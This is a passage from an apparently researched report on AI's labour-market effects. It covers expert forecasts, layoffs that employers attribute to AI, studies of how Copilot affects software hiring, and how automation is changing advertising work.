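At a 2.5% success rate, almost any checking would cost more than the agent could save. At 41.3%, the agent is worth trying on many projects, but not all. If a run cost the full $150 limit that applied to Fable 5 in July, it would pay off only on projects worth more than about $360, even if checking were free. This assumes that the client can recognise bad work and is in no hurry, and that the agent is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects. The last assumption made the agent look better than it was in 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value.

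Tests on salaried work point the same way. Staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that in October 2026 the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard for an employee. A manager who gets two-thirds of a good report from a model still needs someone to finish it, but may need fewer people than before.

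Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, thinks it is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

### What forecasters expect

Economists are much less alarmed than Amodei. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but annual economic growth to be only 2.5%, compared with about 2% in typical official forecasts. They also expected a small fall in the share of adults who work or look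 for work, about as much as population ageing alone would cause.

Karger and colleagues then asked the experts what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and overtook people at many mental and physical tasks. In that scenario, the experts expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. That is about the same number of job losses as at the low end of Amodei's range, but over roughly 25 years instead of five.

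The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Rapid AI progress therefore gives them only limited reason to change their minds. AI has improved quickly since the survey opened, with the share of Remote Labor Index projects that the best agent could complete rising from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months.

An earlier survey forecast AI progress in 2025 fairly accurately. Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts with results at the end of that year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The median forecast was 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. However, accurate benchmark forecasts are weak evidence that forecasters understand hiring.

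According to an article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), most economists still see little evidence of disruption from AI, but they have begun to take seriously the possibility that it could come soon, and they worry that policymakers are not ready.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts announced in November 2026, the most for a November since 2022. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the cuts (28%) and market and economic conditions for a third.

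From January to November 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, 21% of the total, bringing the count since 2023 to 214,218, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures. That was 160% more than the 54,694 in the same months of 2025, reported in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). All announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510, and much of that fall reflects the end of the federal government's mass cuts, which dominated the 2025 total.

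The job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 equal about 0.1% of US payroll jobs, and the number varies widely from month to month. Employers attributed only 142 cuts to AI in December 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), and about 1,300 in October 2026. Cuts at a few large companies can therefore create an apparent trend.

In November, Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, announced that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. The plan therefore probably accounts for most of the sector's total and a large part of the AI total. It is weak evidence about office jobs, because product supply is mainly factories and logistics. The company will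 also spread the cuts over about four years.

The insurer Allstate plans to reduce its workforce as part of an AI efficiency programme. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the most Challenger has recorded for the industry in any month, including November 2008. The payments firm Block and the software maker Atlassian have also announced large cuts this year and cited AI.

Critics suspect that many firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The total number of cuts fell while the share attributed to AI rose, which could reflect either relabelling or a real increase in AI cuts during a year when other cuts fell. Another reason for doubt is that only 1% of laid-off workers in a Gallup survey blamed AI or automation, compared with Challenger's 21%. The two figures measure different things, because Challenger counts announcements, which come mostly from large companies, but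 the gap is so wide that AI probably plays a small part in ordinary layoffs.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that, according to Challenger and the labour-market data firm Lightcast, a credible plan must name the work that AI changes. This is a sensible test, and P&G's plan partly meets it by giving a department, a size and a date. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, also thinks the latest cuts differ from earlier ones because companies outside technology are linking AI to long-term plans. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes him: "These are consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies". A stronger test would be whether these firms keep the jobs unfilled when business improves. If they rehire for the same work, at home or abroad, AI was not the main reason for the cuts.

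The count can also understate displacement. It misses forgone hiring, which made up most of the losses in the ADP data.

### Slow adoption, resistant work and new tasks

The simplest objection to the broad view is that companies adopt new technology slowly. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to grow more slowly than its benchmark scores. They attribute this to benchmarks that cover only work that is easy to grade, and to developers who train models to do well on them. Anthropic's usage data support the point. Observed exposure in computer jobs is 33%, while β is 94%.

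Delaying layoffs may not make the losses much smaller. If 10% of a department's staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, the department shrinks by 27% in three years without any layoffs.

The delay also makes the view that job losses will be broad harder to reconcile with the claim that AI had already cut junior hiring in early 2023. If firms need years to reorganise, AI cannot have had much effect so soon, unless employers were acting on expectations. The ADP data end in June 2026, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4%. If AI affects jobs mainly by completing whole projects, the ADP data should show little effect.

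Some work will resist automation for longer, including client contact, teamwork and decisions that someone must take responsibility for, such as authorising a drug refill. If these tasks are bottlenecks, cheaper AI can make the people who do them more valuable. But that protects people who already do such work more than it protects beginners, who mostly prepare material for them.

The most important reply is that AI will also create new tasks, which is how earlier economies absorbed automation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, and that clients combine skills in new ways. Most of the Remote Labor Index's projects also came from Upwork, so demand for new work is growing in the market where AI's ability to replace freelancers is best documented. But the study does not prove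 that freelancers as a group are gaining. Clients with AI projects may simply be richer, the figures do not show what happened to people whose work disappeared, and both companies profit from the idea that AI creates work.

Mazeika and colleagues would answer that AI can learn the new tasks too. The disagreement is over whether it learns them faster than customers invent them, which the index can't test because its projects are fixed. Employment can also hold up, even where AI does most of each job, if cheaper reports and designs lead clients to order many more of them.

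### Which forecasts can already be checked

Few of the employment forecasts have reached their deadlines. The table sets the main ones against the evidence so far.

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: US unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2026 to May 2030 | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs down about 11% in ADP's sample by June |
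| Karger and colleagues: 55% of adults in the labour force if AI advances rapidly | 2050 | Too early to tell |
| Epoch AI's survey: 40% on FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40.7% |
| P&G: 20–30% fewer product-supply staff | 2030 | Announced in November |

The early end of Amodei's range has passed without a spike in unemployment. To reach even 10% by May 2030, the unemployment rate would have to rise by about 1.7 percentage points a year from November 2026. His forecast for entry-level jobs is harder to check, because he did not define them or say whether the loss should include jobs that were never created. An 11% fall is far from the half he forecast, and causes other than AI may account for part of it.

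## Software developers: does adopting AI reduce hiring?

Software is the best place to test whether AI displaces office workers, because developers use it more than anyone else. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of the US workforce but accounted for more than a third of the conversations in Anthropic's first set of Claude usage data, nearly all of them about programming. Crane and Soto argue that if generative AI is going to change the job market substantially, the effects should appear here first. Few regulations limit its use, since a company needs no licence to sell machine-written code. The data are also better than in most other occupations, where researchers have to infer who uses AI from exposure scores. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where developers store and review code, records which firms bought its AI assistant, Copilot, and when.

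### Slower growth since ChatGPT

Crane and Soto define coders by skill instead of job title. O*NET rates the importance of programming in most occupations from 1 to 5, and they set the cut-off at 2.76. Their list runs from computer programmers (4.75) to computer scientists and web developers (2.78), and includes some less obvious occupations, such as astronomers and people who program machine tools. Computer managers (2.75) fall just below the cut-off. O*NET has no rating for software developers, the largest group, but Crane and Soto included them because developers say they do a lot of programming. By this definition, coders made up 3.7% of US employment in 2022, or about 5.7 million people.

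Their number grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, growth went from 6.1% a year to roughly zero. A slump in the technology industry could have done this without any help from AI, so Crane and Soto calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had kept a fixed share of the workforce in every industry:

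z = Σ_i s_i × g_i

Here s_i is the share of all coders who work in industry i, and g_i is the growth of that industry's employment, excluding coders. Suppose 60% of coders work in software services, which grows by 2%, and 40% in banking, which shrinks by 1%. Coder employment should then grow by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8%. If it doesn't grow at all, the 0.8-point shortfall is specific to coders and isn't explained by growth in their industries.

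| Coder employment | Growth before ChatGPT, % a year | Change afterwards, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | +4.9 | −3.9 |
| Industries with many coders | +6.1 | −6.2 |
| Other industries | +3.9 | −2.0 |
| All industries, relative to z | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Industries with many coders, relative to z | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| Other industries, relative to z | +0.6 | −3.0 |

The control removes only about a fifth of the slowdown, leaving a little over 3 points a year, about the same in both groups of industries. The slowdown is still 3.0 points when the economists leave out the pandemic, and 4.4 when they leave out 2022 and 2023. They find no clear change in the fifth of jobs where people use Claude least. The number of coders was already falling by about 1% a year relative to other staff in their industries before ChatGPT, so the 3 points are an acceleration of an older trend.

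Three years at 3% comes to roughly 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated that many jobs, since many would-be coders will have found other work, possibly in management jobs that now use their coding skills. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) add in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that the method misses self-employment, so some of the missing coders may have started businesses.

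The date of the slowdown is uncertain too. The gap between coders and their industries widens noticeably only in mid-2024, but a formal test for breaks in the series finds one in June 2022, before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test is mixing up the end of the pandemic with the arrival of AI. Another possible cause is the tax change that made developers more expensive from 2022, although the slowdown outside the coder-heavy industries is evidence against it. Coders' wages show no break. The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When the economists make the group a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stay negative, but about half lose statistical significance.

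### A natural experiment at 5,425 firms

Crane and Soto's data do not show which employers use AI. GitHub's do, and its sales calendar created a natural experiment.

GitHub Enterprise, the version of GitHub for large organisations, is not an AI tool. Customers review their contracts for it once a year on average, on dates that were already set when GitHub started selling Copilot to companies in January 2023. Large firms let staff use only software that the purchasing department has approved, so the next contract review was a natural moment for GitHub to offer Copilot. A firm with a review in February got the offer months before one with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

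*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies 5,425 firms based in the Americas and Europe, which had about 8,300 workers on average and together employed more than a third of US technology staff. It uses GitHub's records to identify when each firm first bought Copilot, and LinkedIn profiles to track whom each firm hired and who left from January 2021 to June 2025. Dillon works at Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

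A contract review raised the chance that a firm had adopted Copilot twelve months later by 19.3 percentage points. It also lowered hiring of technical staff by 0.087 in logs, or about 8%. That 8% is an average over all reviewed firms, and most of them either would have bought Copilot anyway or still hadn't. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the fifth of firms that it persuaded must account for the whole fall. The effect of Copilot on those firms is therefore the first number divided by the second:

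−0.087 / 0.193 = −0.45

e^(−0.45) − 1 = −0.36

Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, adoption cut technical hiring by about 36%. The table gives the main results.

| Outcome at firms that adopted because of a review | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of all technical staff | −36% | −3% to −65% |
| Hiring of software engineers | −35% | −0.4% to −67% |
| Hiring of junior software engineers | −45% | −1% to −85% |
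| Hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers | No detectable change | |
| Departures of technical staff | No detectable change | |

The intervals are so wide that the true effect could be very small or very large. One likely reason is that firms review their contracts about once a year, so few were still waiting for a first review when the early ones reached the twelve-month mark. The junior figure comes from comparing junior with senior hires at the same firms, and the estimate behind it narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. When Raymond and Dillon treat each technical role at each firm as a separate observation, hiring falls by only about 2% on average after a review, which they can't distinguish from zero.

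The pattern across jobs is more convincing than the size of the average effect. The two researchers used a language model to estimate, from a million job descriptions from before Copilot's launch, how much of each role consists of writing, testing and documenting code. Hiring fell more in roles with more coding, and after accounting for this, being junior made no further difference. Junior software engineers lost out because they spend more of their time on code. Junior infrastructure engineers, who keep servers and networks running, did not lose out at all, as they would have in a general freeze on hiring beginners.

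The calculation assumes that a contract review affects hiring only through Copilot. If a review also prompted managers to cut budgets, any resulting fall in hiring would be wrongly attributed to Copilot. As a check, Raymond and Dillon looked at financial analysts and accountants, who are exposed to generative AI but have no use for Copilot. Hiring of both was unchanged after a review. This rules out a company-wide cut in hiring, though accountants are a weaker check because their hiring had already been drifting before the reviews. Reviews may still have led managers to look harder at software teams in particular. The method also assumes that Copilot's effect depends on whether a firm has it, not on how long the firm has had it, which is doubtful if firms take time to reorganise.

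Technical headcount showed no detectable change after twelve months, which is consistent with the cut in hiring. Firms in the sample hired about 2.5% of their headcount each month before Copilot, or 30% a year. If technical staff turn over at that rate, a 36% cut in hiring for a year would leave a firm's technical workforce about 11% smaller than otherwise. Only a fifth of reviewed firms adopted because of the review, so the average reduction across all reviewed firms would be about 2%, or less if the cut came in gradually, which is too small to detect in data this noisy.

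By the same arithmetic, the cut in hiring could be temporary. A firm that becomes 10% more productive but sells no more needs about 9% fewer people. If it normally hires the equivalent of 30% of its workforce each year, it can make that reduction by hiring about 30% fewer people for one year. After that, it would need to replace almost as many leavers as before. A 36% fall in hiring in the first year is therefore compatible with a modest permanent loss of jobs. Data for 2025 and 2026 should show whether hiring recovered.

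### Why a simple comparison gives the opposite answer

Several studies find that firms hire more engineers after adopting AI. The most careful is *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (2026), by Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues at LinkedIn and GitHub. They compared firms that adopted Copilot with similar firms that didn't, and found that adopters were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month. Entry-level hires drove the increase. The study covered about 26,000 firms from 2018 to 2024, and the increase was 6.6% for entry-level engineers who don't manage anyone, according to Amor's interview with Carpanelli, *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* also reports that adopters hire engineers faster.

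Raymond and Dillon can reproduce this kind of result with their own data. When they ignore the contract dates and compare the change in software engineering headcount after adoption with the change at firms that had not adopted, Copilot appears to raise employment by 1.8%. This is because the firms that bought it were already growing faster. Between 2021 and 2022, before Copilot was on sale to companies, the number of software engineers rose by 15.6% at firms that later adopted it and by 10.3% at firms that didn't. Adopters were also two and a half times as large as non-adopters.

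This can make a negative effect look positive. If the 5.3-point difference in growth had continued and Copilot had reduced headcount at adopters by 3.5%, a simple comparison would show adopters ahead by 1.8 points, and Copilot would seem to have caused growth. A small part of the earlier difference would be enough to hide a small negative effect.

Baird and colleagues tried to account for this problem by matching adopters with similar non-adopters. They also checked share prices and found no sign that adopters were simply doing better financially. Increases in hiring were larger at firms where more engineers used Copilot, although firms with growing engineering teams may also buy more licences. Carpanelli told Amor that the extra hiring partly reflects early adopters being more technically mature and better resourced. She thinks the hiring result needs to be re-examined now that coding tools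 can carry out whole tasks.

Baird and colleagues measure whether a firm hired at least one software engineer in a month, so a firm that cuts its hires from 15 to ten counts as unchanged, while Raymond and Dillon measure how many it hired. Raymond and Dillon's result applies only to firms that bought Copilot because a review came up, and these may have been lukewarm buyers looking for savings. An ambitious software company that bought it on the first day may have used it to build more products and hired more people. If so, AI could raise hiring at some firms and lower it at others, and neither study would give the average for the whole industry. The contract dates are better evidence on the narrower question of what Copilot did to hiring, because matching can adjust only for differences that researchers can observe.

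### Fewer junior adverts, higher requirements

Job adverts cover employers outside the Copilot studies. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) compared US adverts for software developers asking for up to three years' experience with those asking for four or more. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior adverts fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. Junior adverts also fell relative to senior ones in other computer occupations, but the relative fall in software was 11% to 13% larger. Mechanical engineering, which employs similarly educated people to do more physical work, showed no such shift.

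Employers also asked for more experience in the adverts that remained. The average requirement for developers rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. This was mainly because employers raised the requirements for the same job titles, not because they advertised more senior positions. When Westby and colleagues held the mix of job titles at its 2022 level and let the requirements for each title change, the average rose by about 0.35 years. When they held the requirements constant and let the mix change, it rose by only 0.01.

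Even junior adverts that mentioned at least one AI or machine-learning skill fell by 46%, from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 two years later, while the equivalent senior adverts fell by 9%. The paper gives 86% and 10%, apparently because it divides by the later figures. Skills such as problem solving and attention to detail became more associated with junior adverts than earlier trends predicted.

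AI may not explain all of this. The shift in adverts appears almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, before companies could buy Copilot for their staff, so it must reflect expectations or something other than AI. Westby and colleagues also note earlier research showing that employers ask for more experience whenever the job market is weak and applicants are plentiful, and the market for developers was very weak in 2023. The comparison with mechanical engineers only partly rules this out, because their market did not collapse in the same way. Iscenko and Curto Millet, who looked at exposed occupations as a group, found junior and senior adverts falling roughly in parallel.

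### Whether cheaper software creates enough work

Optimists expect that as software gets cheaper, customers will buy enough more of it for developers to keep their jobs. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, reports that the US had 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Real software output per developer rose by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades. Total output rose faster, by 9.3% a year, so the industry needed more people.

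Bessen points out that output per developer has risen by 150% since 2003, thanks to better tools, cloud computing and free shared code, and that employment rose throughout. He finds it hard to see why a further 50% gain from AI would have the opposite effect. One possible reason is that AI's gains may come faster. Customers had 22 years to find uses for the earlier gains, and Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to be elastic in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products.

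The argument needs a demand elasticity above one, and Bessen's figures allow a rough test. If lower prices from higher productivity explained all the growth in software output, the elasticity would be

ln(1.093) / ln(1.060) ≈ 1.5

But companies would have bought more software in these years even at constant prices, as the economy grew and more business moved online. If that underlying growth was 3% a year, the elasticity falls to about 1.0, and if it was 5%, to about 0.7. The data are therefore compatible with an elasticity above or below 1. They also don't show whether productivity affected hiring or hiring affected productivity. Productivity here is output divided by the number of developers, so if firms freeze hiring for any reason and keep selling, measured productivity goes up.

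A stricter test is whether job growth rose when productivity growth did. Productivity growth rose by about 2 points a year after 2022, which, with an elasticity of 1.5, should have added about one point a year to the growth of developer jobs. Crane and Soto found that growth in coder employment instead slowed by almost 4 points. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom explain some of the slowdown, and coders are a broader group than Bessen's developers, but these figures show no sign of AI creating more coding work than it saves. The growth in Bessen's headcount is good evidence against a collapse but weak evidence that AI is neutral for jobs.

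Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are also optimistic about demand, and they argue that AI won't replace developers. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing the product and taking responsibility for its failures. AI has shortened the building stage but barely changed the other two, which depend on understanding the customer and on someone being accountable. Coding is also only part of the job, with studies putting it at between 9% and 61% of developers' time.

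Narayanan and Kapoor also examined layoffs that software firms attributed to AI and found other causes in every case. The payments firm Block, which cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April after an activist investor demanded savings. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. By late May 2026, only Nespresso, which accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, had answered yes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may under-report, and that layoffs don't capture slower hiring, which is how AI mostly affects employment.

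### Much more code, slightly more software

If human work at either end limits what developers can finish, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this on more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until a task is done. The table shows developers' output after adopting all three, as a multiple of their output before.

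| Stage of production | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and released 30% more software. From the way the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that one is a very poor substitute for the other. In Steele and Cruz's example of software and analyst hours, this elasticity corresponds to a ρ of −3. Doubling the software's efficiency then raises output from 10 to 12.1, and making it infinitely efficient raises output only to 12.6. The example simplifies a model with several stages to one, but the important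 point is that output has a limit.

The ceiling helps experienced developers, since someone still has to review the code, but hurts anyone whose job is mainly to write it. It can move, though, as autocomplete raised releases by 10% and agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 20%. AI may also learn to review code, and Demirer and colleagues say the bottleneck could ease if tools produce code that needs less checking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI takes over some decisions, people will move on to harder ones because software keeps getting more complex, but nobody has tested that yet.

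A 30% gain in releases would raise employment by about 14% if the elasticity of demand were 1.5, and lower it by about 12% if it were 0.5. The evidence so far that customers want the extra software is not encouraging. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number had risen since mid-2025 in most of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the stores, and more of the apps failed to find even a modest audience.

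Narayanan and Kapoor reply that phone apps compete for a fixed amount of people's attention, whereas companies have endless processes they could still hand over to software. That is plausible, and the app stores leave out the software that companies build for themselves or buy from contractors, which a large share of coders work on. The app data are therefore a poor test of the market where most developers work, and the case for elastic demand there rests more on history than on anything measured since agents arrived. Demirer and colleagues also can't judge software quality directly, and they warn that results from software, the most advanced use of generative AI, may not apply to other work.

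### Developer jobs in late 2026

Software employment is still growing, but more slowly than before ChatGPT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.9 million jobs for software developers and testers in 2025 and projects 185,400 more by 2035, or growth of about 0.9% a year. That is much faster than the average occupation and close to the growth in coder employment since ChatGPT, but far below the 4.9% a year before it. The Bureau's total is lower than Bessen's 2.5 million, presumably because the sources define the job differently.

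Vacancies have recovered a little, but from a low base. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software listings were up 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen by about 20%. Developer openings on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023 and were then mostly flat, according to Crane and Soto, so a 15% rise would still leave them more than 40% below their peak. In November, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) found that demand for engineers had stalled, based on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and a database of job changes.

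The growth in senior and AI-related listings fits both the contract-review study, in which hiring fell most for people who mainly write code, and the optimists' view that deciding and checking become more valuable. In both accounts, the losses fall on beginners. The ADP data show a similar gap among young workers even outside technology firms.

Software engineers may be doing better than their colleagues. Engineering hiring at large technology companies is down 11% since 2019, compared with 25% for all hiring, according to a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire described in IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard*. SignalFire ranks engineering among the jobs AI has affected least, and marketing and design among those it has affected more. Rachitsky reports that demand for designers at technology companies has fallen to a record low, while demand for product managers,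 who decide what to build, is growing.

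## What AI does in advertising work

Software has been buying online ad space for well over a decade. Generative AI has added tools that write and design the ads, and agents that can set up a whole campaign. When a company has $50,000 to advertise a new walking boot, an account manager at its agency traditionally agrees the brief, planners choose the audience and the media, a copywriter and a designer make the ads, production staff adapt them to each format, a media buyer buys the space and an analyst reports the results. By late 2026, software could do part of the work at every step.

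### From the brief to the finished ads

The brief sets out what the client wants to sell, to whom and for how much. Clients used to write it themselves, and the account manager asked questions until it made sense. Many clients now have a chatbot write it. *Agencies find AI overuse is leading to brief bloat* (Bradley, 2026) cites a survey by the ad-software firm Basis Technologies in which 56.4% of marketers and agencies used AI to write briefs. Nadja Bellan-White, who runs the agency M&C Saatchi in North America, guesses that clients used AI to write 85% of the briefs they send her. Some run to hundreds of pages of jargon with little about what the client wants. Using AI saves the client time, but agency staff lose time reading the briefs, and the account manager still has to ask the questions.

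Media planners used to work out from surveys and past sales who buys a product and how to split the budget between media such as video and search. Large agencies now have their own software for choosing audiences, comparing budgets and measuring which media work. Forrester's *Power, Precision, And Production Create A New Media Agency Landscape* lists Omnicom's Omni and WPP's Open Media Studio as examples. People still decide what the brand should stand for and judge which of the software's plans the client will accept.

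Writing and design have changed most since ChatGPT's release. A chatbot can draft fifty headlines in the time a copywriter takes to read the brief. An image from the AI model DALL-E 3 cost $0.04 in 2024, compared with $100 from a freelance designer, according to TUM School of Management (2024). Fifty images for a boot advertisement would therefore cost $2 instead of $5,000. The real saving is smaller, because a freelancer would charge less for a variation than for a new picture, and someone has to discard the images that show the wrong boot.

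Junior designers and production staff usually did the routine work of making different versions of an ad. Meta's Ads Creative Studio now makes versions of one video by changing the sound, length, captions or closing scene, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026). Meta has also trained AdLlama, a model that writes variations of ad text, on how past ads performed instead of on hand-picked examples of good writing. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a ten-week randomised test of AdLlama on 34,849 US advertisers. The test compared it with another AI model, so it doesn't show how either would do against a copywriter.

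*AgenticGen* (2026), a research system, automates more of the creative decisions. It chooses how to sell the product, drafts a video and uses people's responses to the live ad to improve its next choices. Those responses are noisy because they also depend on whom the platform shows the ad to.

### Buying space by auction

When somebody opens a web page, the publisher's software puts the ad space up for auction, advertisers' software bids, and the winning ad appears as the page loads. These auctions are too fast and too numerous for a person to do the bidding. Jeff Green, the chief executive of The Trade Desk, says its software gets 20 million opportunities to bid every second and has at most 10 milliseconds for each, according to PPC Land (2026).

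In its simplest form, the most an advertiser should bid to show an ad once is

b = p × v

where p is the chance that this viewer buys because of the ad and v is the profit on a sale. Suppose the boot maker earns $60 on a pair. For a viewer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of buying, the space is worth 0.6 cents. For somebody who has been reading boot reviews, with a chance of 1 in 2,000, it is worth 3 cents. The software estimates p from past behaviour with machine learning that predates ChatGPT.

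This older automation ended most haggling over individual ad spaces, but it gave media buyers new work choosing audiences, setting bids and moving money towards the ads that did best. The platforms have since automated much of that work. *Advertising Agencies*, a commentary page by the research and advisory firm Forrester, calls media buying "the push of a button".

### Campaigns that need only a goal and a budget

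In Meta's automated campaigns, called Advantage+, the advertiser supplies only a budget, a country, an objective such as sales, and some pictures and text. Meta's system then chooses who sees which version of the ad, where they see it and what to pay (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). If the advertiser turns off any of three automated settings, the whole campaign loses its Advantage+ status.

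In June 2026, Meta announced an "end-to-end" suite of AI tools that would leave advertisers to provide only context and guidance (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). The suite is arriving in stages. Meta has begun rolling out tools for making ads, writing text and testing versions (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). In October, it was still testing a feature that advises on which ads work and an improved conversational guide (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*).

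Google's equivalent, Performance Max, places ads across Google's own services, including search and YouTube. In March 2026 Google told advertisers it would start adding AI voice-overs to their silent videos, reading from the headlines and descriptions they had already supplied. Advertisers who didn't want this had to switch it off separately in every campaign, PPC Land reports. This automation made some extra work for media buyers, since an agency with hundreds of campaigns had to check each one.

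ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026. Search advertisers traditionally pick keywords, but OpenAI's system uses a language model to work out what a person wants over several turns of conversation, then runs an auction and places the ad (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). Advertisers can set budgets and bids and upload ads through Magnite or its rival PubMatic, but OpenAI decides where the ads appear (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels*, 2026).

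At first, OpenAI asked advertisers to spend at least $200,000 and charged $60 per thousand showings, while many ads on Meta cost under $20. At $60 the boot maker would need one sale per 1,000 showings to break even, and at $20 one per 3,000. OpenAI has since opened the service to much smaller buyers. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which is under 2% of Amazon's $56 billion from advertising in 2025. In September OpenAI introduced a way to create ads by typing a few prompts. Its Sponsored Agents, which let people talk to an advertiser's own chatbot after clicking an ad, were still in testing, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising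 with AI*.

Each of these tools spends money mainly on its owner's platform. Meta has no reason to tell the boot maker that Google would be a better buy, so dividing the budget between platforms is still a job for an agency or the client's own staff. Agents that buy across platforms could take over that job. The Trade Desk was testing Claude for setting up campaigns in March, and the agency Butler/Till found that its first tests of buying with agents lowered costs, PPC Land reports. The ad-technology firm Perion says that its agent, which works across several buying systems, helped one client increase its spending from $50,000 to $20 million in two years. The increase benefits Perion but doesn't show that the ads worked.

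In Digiday's *Agentic advertising is closer than you think and further than you hope*, an Nvidia executive said AI agents could be trading with one another at scale within six to 12 months. He saw responsibility for clients' money as the main obstacle. EMARKETER expects wide adoption to take years, and its *Agentic Media Buying* describes two competing technical standards. Media buyers on the open web therefore have more time before automation than those on Meta or Google, where software already does most of their old job.

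### Measuring the results

Analysts used to gather figures from each platform and write the weekly report, but dashboards now do most of this work. The first advertisers on ChatGPT received weekly spreadsheets of clicks and impressions, but by October OpenAI had added more measurement tools and outside partners, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

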